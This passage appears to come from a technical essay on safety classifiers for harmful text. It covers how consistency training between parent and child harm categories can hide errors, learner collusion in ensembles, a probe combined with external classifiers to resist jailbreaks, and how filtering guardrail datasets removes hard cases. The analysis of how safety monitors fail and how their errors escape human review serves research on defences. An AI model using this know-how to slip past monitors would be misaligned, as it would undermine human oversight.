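Raising the parent head's score catches 45 more harmful texts and adds 15 false alarms, which halves the number of wrong verdicts. Suppressing the child head's score loses 45 correct detections and removes 15 false alarms, which increases the number of wrong verdicts by half. The violation rate is zero in both cases.

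In a test of 100,000 texts with two verdicts each, an increase from 60 to 90 wrong verdicts lowers overall accuracy by only 0.015 percentage points.

The better change depends on how many of the child's detections are right. If only 15 of the 60 texts were harmful, raising the parent would leave 90 wrong verdicts across the two classifiers, and suppressing the child would leave 30. Someone has to label the texts to find this proportion, because it can't be calculated from the violations alone.

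The effect on users also depends on how the operator uses the verdicts. If the system blocks a text whenever either head flags it, all 60 texts are already blocked. Raising the parent scores then changes nothing for users, but lowering the child scores enough to remove the flags lets 45 harmful texts through. A constraint loss will probably raise some parent scores and lower some child scores, in proportions that depend on its formula, the initial scores and the labelled data.

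### Why independent errors are useful

Combining classifiers helps only to the extent that they fail on different inputs. Two ensemble experiments show how training can weaken this benefit and how a developer can preserve it.

Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, compared two ways of training networks whose predictions are later averaged. In independent training, each network minimises its own loss. In joint training, the networks together minimise the loss of their average prediction. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, independent training was more accurate with all eight network designs, by 4 to 14 percentage points, even though joint training optimises what the test measures. For example, five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.10% accuracy with independent training and 62.74% with joint training.

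The explanation starts from a definition of diversity:

diversity = average loss of the individual networks − loss of their average prediction

Suppose the correct value is 10 and two networks both predict 9. With squared error, each network's loss is 1 and so is the ensemble's, so diversity is 0. If the predictions move to 4 and 14, their average is still 9 and the ensemble's loss is still 1. The individual losses become 36 and 16, which average 26, so diversity rises to 25. The networks seem to disagree strongly, but the ensemble has no new information.

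Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion. To test for it, they trained ensembles on four regression datasets with the loss

average individual loss − β × diversity

which gives independent training when β is 0 and joint training when β is 1. As β approached 1, diversity rose sharply, often far above the ensemble's own error. Much of it was artificial. Removing each network's constant offset left the ensemble's predictions unchanged but typically eliminated about half of the diversity. The networks had also come to depend on one another, so leaving out a few at random increased the ensemble's error much more than it did after independent training.

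Training exaggerated disagreement in this experiment, while consistency training may remove it. The problem is similar, because once the training objective depends on how the outputs relate to one another, that relationship is no longer independent evidence of how much the networks have learned.

Cunningham and colleagues kept their three classifiers separate and combined only the raw outputs. One was the linear probe described earlier, which reads the activations of the protected model, Claude Sonnet 4. The other two were external classifiers that read the text, one based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and one about a third of that size. The researchers took a weighted average of the outputs for different pairs of classifiers and measured how often attacks succeeded.

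The best pair was the probe and the larger external classifier, which together beat either one alone by a wide margin. Pairing the two external classifiers helped only modestly. On the same jailbreak attempts, the two external classifiers' scores also correlated more with each other than the probe's scores did with the larger classifier's. The researchers conclude that the probe uses different signals, although it was trained on the same kind of data.

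Two details weaken the comparison. The researchers chose the weights on the test set, though equal weights worked nearly as well for the best pair. The probe was also more accurate than the smaller external classifier, so the best pair may have won partly because its second member was stronger.

Neither of these two studies tests consistency between harm categories, because their ensembles contain no logical rules. But the studies suggest that developers should check whether linking classifiers' outputs during training makes their errors less independent.

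### When only the broad category fits

Some disagreement between a parent and its children is useful and breaks no rule. *Beyond Novelty Detection* (Weinshall, Hermansky and colleagues, 2008) studies inputs on which general and specific classifiers conflict. *Identification of Novel Classes in Object Class Recognition* (Zweig, Eshar and Weinshall, 2009) builds on this idea with a test in which an input probably belongs to a new subcategory if the general classifier accepts it and the specific ones reject it. A photograph of an unknown species of bird, for example, should count as a bird but not as any known species.

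*Fine-grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification* (Chen, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2022) uses the same idea to decide how specific an answer should be. Its network calculates the probability of each branch of a hierarchy, given the branch above it. To classify an image, the system finds the most probable narrow class, then follows the path to it from the top. If the probability falls below a threshold along the way, it stops and reports the last broad class that passed.

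The researchers removed some classes from a set of 100 ImageNet classes and trained the network on the rest. For an image from a removed class, the correct answer was the closest broader class that the network knew. With one threshold setting, the system was right on 73% of these unfamiliar images and 74% of familiar ones. When it always had to name a narrow class, it was right on about 82% of familiar images but could not give a correct answer for an unfamiliar one. Most of the removed classes came from large branches near the top of the hierarchy, so the correct answers for them were broad, which made the task easier than recognising a new species of bird as a bird.

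A classifier might score a text about a new method of self-harm at 0.8 for the parent category and below 0.1 for every known child category. The rule "child implies parent" allows these scores. But a stricter loss that requires the children's probabilities to add up to the parent's would penalise them, and training could remove the gap between parent and child scores that signals the text is unfamiliar. A separate "other self-harm" category would avoid this problem only if its head learned to recognise methods that were absent from its training data.

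### Disagreement removed from labels

Developers can discard useful disagreement between labels before training starts. Li, Sheng and colleagues built the FineHarm dataset to train the Streaming Content Monitor, their classifier for unfinished responses. Each response already had a label, and a language model then labelled every sentence. The researchers kept a response labelled harmful only if at least one sentence was labelled harmful, and a response labelled harmless only if every sentence was labelled harmless.

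| Response label | Collected | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 14,064 | 12,837 | 91% |
| Harmless | 29,564 | 16,245 | 55% |
| Total | 43,628 | 29,082 | 67% |

The paper describes only one filter, which keeps responses whose labels agree, but it doesn't report how many responses were removed for each reason. If most were removed because their labels disagreed, the filter mainly removed harmless responses that contained a flagged sentence.

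That is plausible because the language model that labelled sentences was instructed to flag any that were "harmful or sensitive", while the response labels concerned harm. A harmless answer about the history of chemical weapons could therefore be removed from the dataset because one sentence was sensitive, even though the conflict between its labels came only from their different criteria.

Such responses are the most likely to cause false alarms, so a classifier should be trained and tested on them. But the researchers filtered the data before splitting it into training, validation and test sets, so the monitor's high test scores come from responses whose labels already agreed. Ordinary traffic probably contains more difficult cases.

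Mo, Wen and colleagues handled disagreement differently when they built GuardZoo, a dataset of 32,460 conversations (*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, May 2026). Three language models from different companies labelled each conversation as safe or unsafe and named any harm categories. The researchers automatically accepted the labels for the 20,133 conversations where all three models agreed on both. Human annotators decided the other 12,327 (38%), so the difficult cases stayed in the dataset.

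This procedure can still miss errors that all three models share. If the models were all wrong on 2% of the conversations they agreed about, GuardZoo would contain about 400 wrong labels that no person had checked. Reviewing a random sample of the unanimous labels by hand would give an estimate of the real number. Publishing the models' original votes with the final labels would also let other developers test whether their classifiers are less confident on disputed cases.

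### Training on contradictory labels

Developers can still train on examples whose labels break a rule. *DOST* (Saha, Garain and colleagues, 2023) uses rules under which certain categories can't occur together. If an example's labels break such a rule, the method ignores all of that example's labels. It finds the category that a slightly older copy of the network scores highest, then trains the network to lower the scores of every category that can't occur with it.

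Suppose an electrocardiogram has labels for both "atrial fibrillation" and "normal sinus rhythm", which can't both be correct. If the older copy scores atrial fibrillation highest, training lowers the score for normal sinus rhythm but doesn't directly raise the score for atrial fibrillation.

The researchers used PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of object, to compare this method with filtering. They added errors until half of the training examples had contradictory labels.

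| Training | F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels only, full dataset | 0.851 | 0.815 |
| Contradictory examples, DOST | 0.836 | 0.798 |
| Contradictory examples removed | 0.820 | 0.768 |
| Contradictory examples, ordinary training | 0.716 | 0.613 |

Macro F1 gives every category equal weight, so it better reflects performance on rare categories. Compared with training on the full correct dataset, filtering lowered macro F1 by 0.047, while DOST lowered it by 0.017. Filtering was still much better than ordinary training on the contradictory labels.

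On the electrocardiograms, again with contradictory labels in half of the training examples, DOST produced 1.6 violations per 100 predictions, compared with 10.1 after filtering and 3.6 for the network trained without contradictory labels. DOST's lower violation rate is not evidence of better accuracy, because a network can easily satisfy rules of this type by lowering its scores.

The method also depends on the network's best guess being right. If a developer adapted it to parent and child categories by trusting the more confident head, a parent head that confidently missed technical language could train the child head to miss it too. The errors added in the photograph experiment were artificial, whereas human annotators may repeat the same mistake, as Cisco's did with piracy. If annotators forgot a parent label, adding it is better than filtering or guessing.

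### Designs that keep conflicts visible

A developer can give users consistent verdicts and still keep the original conflicts for later inspection. The designs differ in what they preserve.

| Design | What the operator can still see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint loss | Violations that remain after training | Heads may now share errors |
| Constraint layer with stored raw scores | Which heads conflicted, and by how much | Training through the layer changes what a conflict means |
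| Probability of forbidden worlds | One measure of conflict across all the rules | Doesn't identify the wrong head |
| Separately trained head | Conflicts with a head that had no consistency training | Requires another model |
| Repair after training, with human review | Original conflicts and the reviewers' decisions | Takes staff time and misses shared errors |

Storing raw scores takes little space, but their usefulness depends on how the heads were trained. If the developer trains the heads on labels alone and adds the consistency layer afterwards, a conflict between raw scores means the same thing it would without the layer. If the developer trains the heads through a layer such as C-HMCNN's, a conflict may only mean that one head has learned to rely on another's score.

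The probability of forbidden worlds summarises how much the classifiers' scores conflict on one text, but it is also above zero for many coherent scores. An operator who wants to rank only real violations can use the hinge penalty instead. Semantic loss directly trains the probability of forbidden worlds towards zero, so a low value after that training is weaker evidence that the verdicts are right.

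A separately trained head provides a check that consistency training can't alter, but the choice of head matters. In the example with 60 violations, if training suppresses the child head, its outputs will no longer conflict with those of a spare parent head. A spare child head would still flag all 60 texts, which would show that the trained child head had stopped flagging them. The easiest approach is to keep the old classifier and run it beside the new one for a while, so that reviewers can label the texts on which the verdicts changed.

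The spare head should also differ from the main classifier in more than its random starting point. Cunningham and colleagues' results suggest that a second classifier can be more useful when it takes a different kind of input, such as a language model's activations. Different training labels would help too, because two heads trained on the same wrong labels will probably make the same errors.

Another option is a separate model that predicts when the classifier is wrong. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested such models on datasets they had not been trained on and found that they could still identify some of a guardrail's errors. Their benefit over always trusting the guardrail generally shrank as the guardrail became more accurate, partly because there were fewer errors to find.

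The Streaming Content Monitor's response head is discarded after training, so an operator can't compare its score with the token scores in use. Keeping the head would allow a final check of each completed response, although that check would be less independent than one from a separate classifier because the head and the token scorer were trained together.

Human reviewers can examine conflicts to determine which head was wrong and whether the rule is sound. If 60 in every 100,000 texts break a rule, a service that handles a million texts a day would produce 600 conflicts daily. If that is too many to review, the operator could review a random sample. Reviewers also need a random sample of texts on which the heads agree, because shared errors don't produce conflicts.

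### How to tell correction from concealment

To measure the effect of consistency training, researchers could train four versions of the same classifier, each with several random starting points:

- ordinary training on labels
- ordinary training, with the scores repaired afterwards
- training with the constraint loss
- training with a general penalty on uncertain predictions, which contains no rule

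The repaired version shows how much improvement comes from coherent scores alone, and the version with a general penalty shows how much comes from greater confidence. Greater confidence accounted for most of semantic loss's gain on handwritten digits.

The test set needs known examples of each child category, harmless texts with similar vocabulary, and a random sample of ordinary traffic. It should also include texts on which the versions give different verdicts. The researchers would analyse these separately because they aren't a random sample. Annotators should label all the texts without seeing any scores, and the dataset should keep any disagreements between annotators.

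Several measurements would then separate correction from concealment:

| Measurement | If training corrects errors | If training hides errors |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | Falls | Falls |
| Former violations with both verdicts now right | Most | Few |
| Recall for the child category | Steady or higher | Often lower |
| Harmful texts that both heads miss | Steady or fewer | More |
| Errors that reviewers can't find through conflicts | Fewer | More |

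The most direct measure of correction is the share of former violations where both verdicts are now right. In the example, this share is 75% if training raises every parent and 25% if it suppresses every child. Labelling 60 former violations would estimate a share of 75% to within about 11 percentage points, which is enough to tell the two cases apart.

Researchers should compare recall at the same false-alarm rate, choosing each version's thresholds on separate validation data. Otherwise a loss that raises every score will seem to improve recall, and one that lowers every score will seem to reduce false alarms.

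Researchers could detect the effect of correlated errors by counting the texts that both heads miss. Among 500 texts that contain self-harm instructions, a joint miss rate of 1% would mean that both heads miss 5 texts, and a rate of 5.5% would mean about 28. Some correlation is unavoidable because some texts are difficult for any classifier. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the difficulty of the test items explained much of the correlation between safeguards, so researchers need to compare the versions on the same texts.

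Developers should repeat the tests on a kind of self-harm that they left out of the training data. A classifier may satisfy the rule on familiar texts because it has learned both categories, but satisfy it on unfamiliar ones only because neither head flags them. Texts that are real exceptions to a rule need a separate test, in which the classifier should still violate the rule after training.

Researchers should measure how many errors remain after human review, because consistency training can correct some errors and hide others. Suppose a classifier makes 200 errors on 100,000 texts, and reviewers check the 1,000 texts on which it conflicts most with related classifiers. If 120 of the errors are in those texts, the other 80 reach users. Consistency training might reduce the total to 150 errors but leave only 15 of them in the 1,000 texts that reviewers check. The classifier would then be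 more accurate, but the errors reaching users would rise from 80 to 135.
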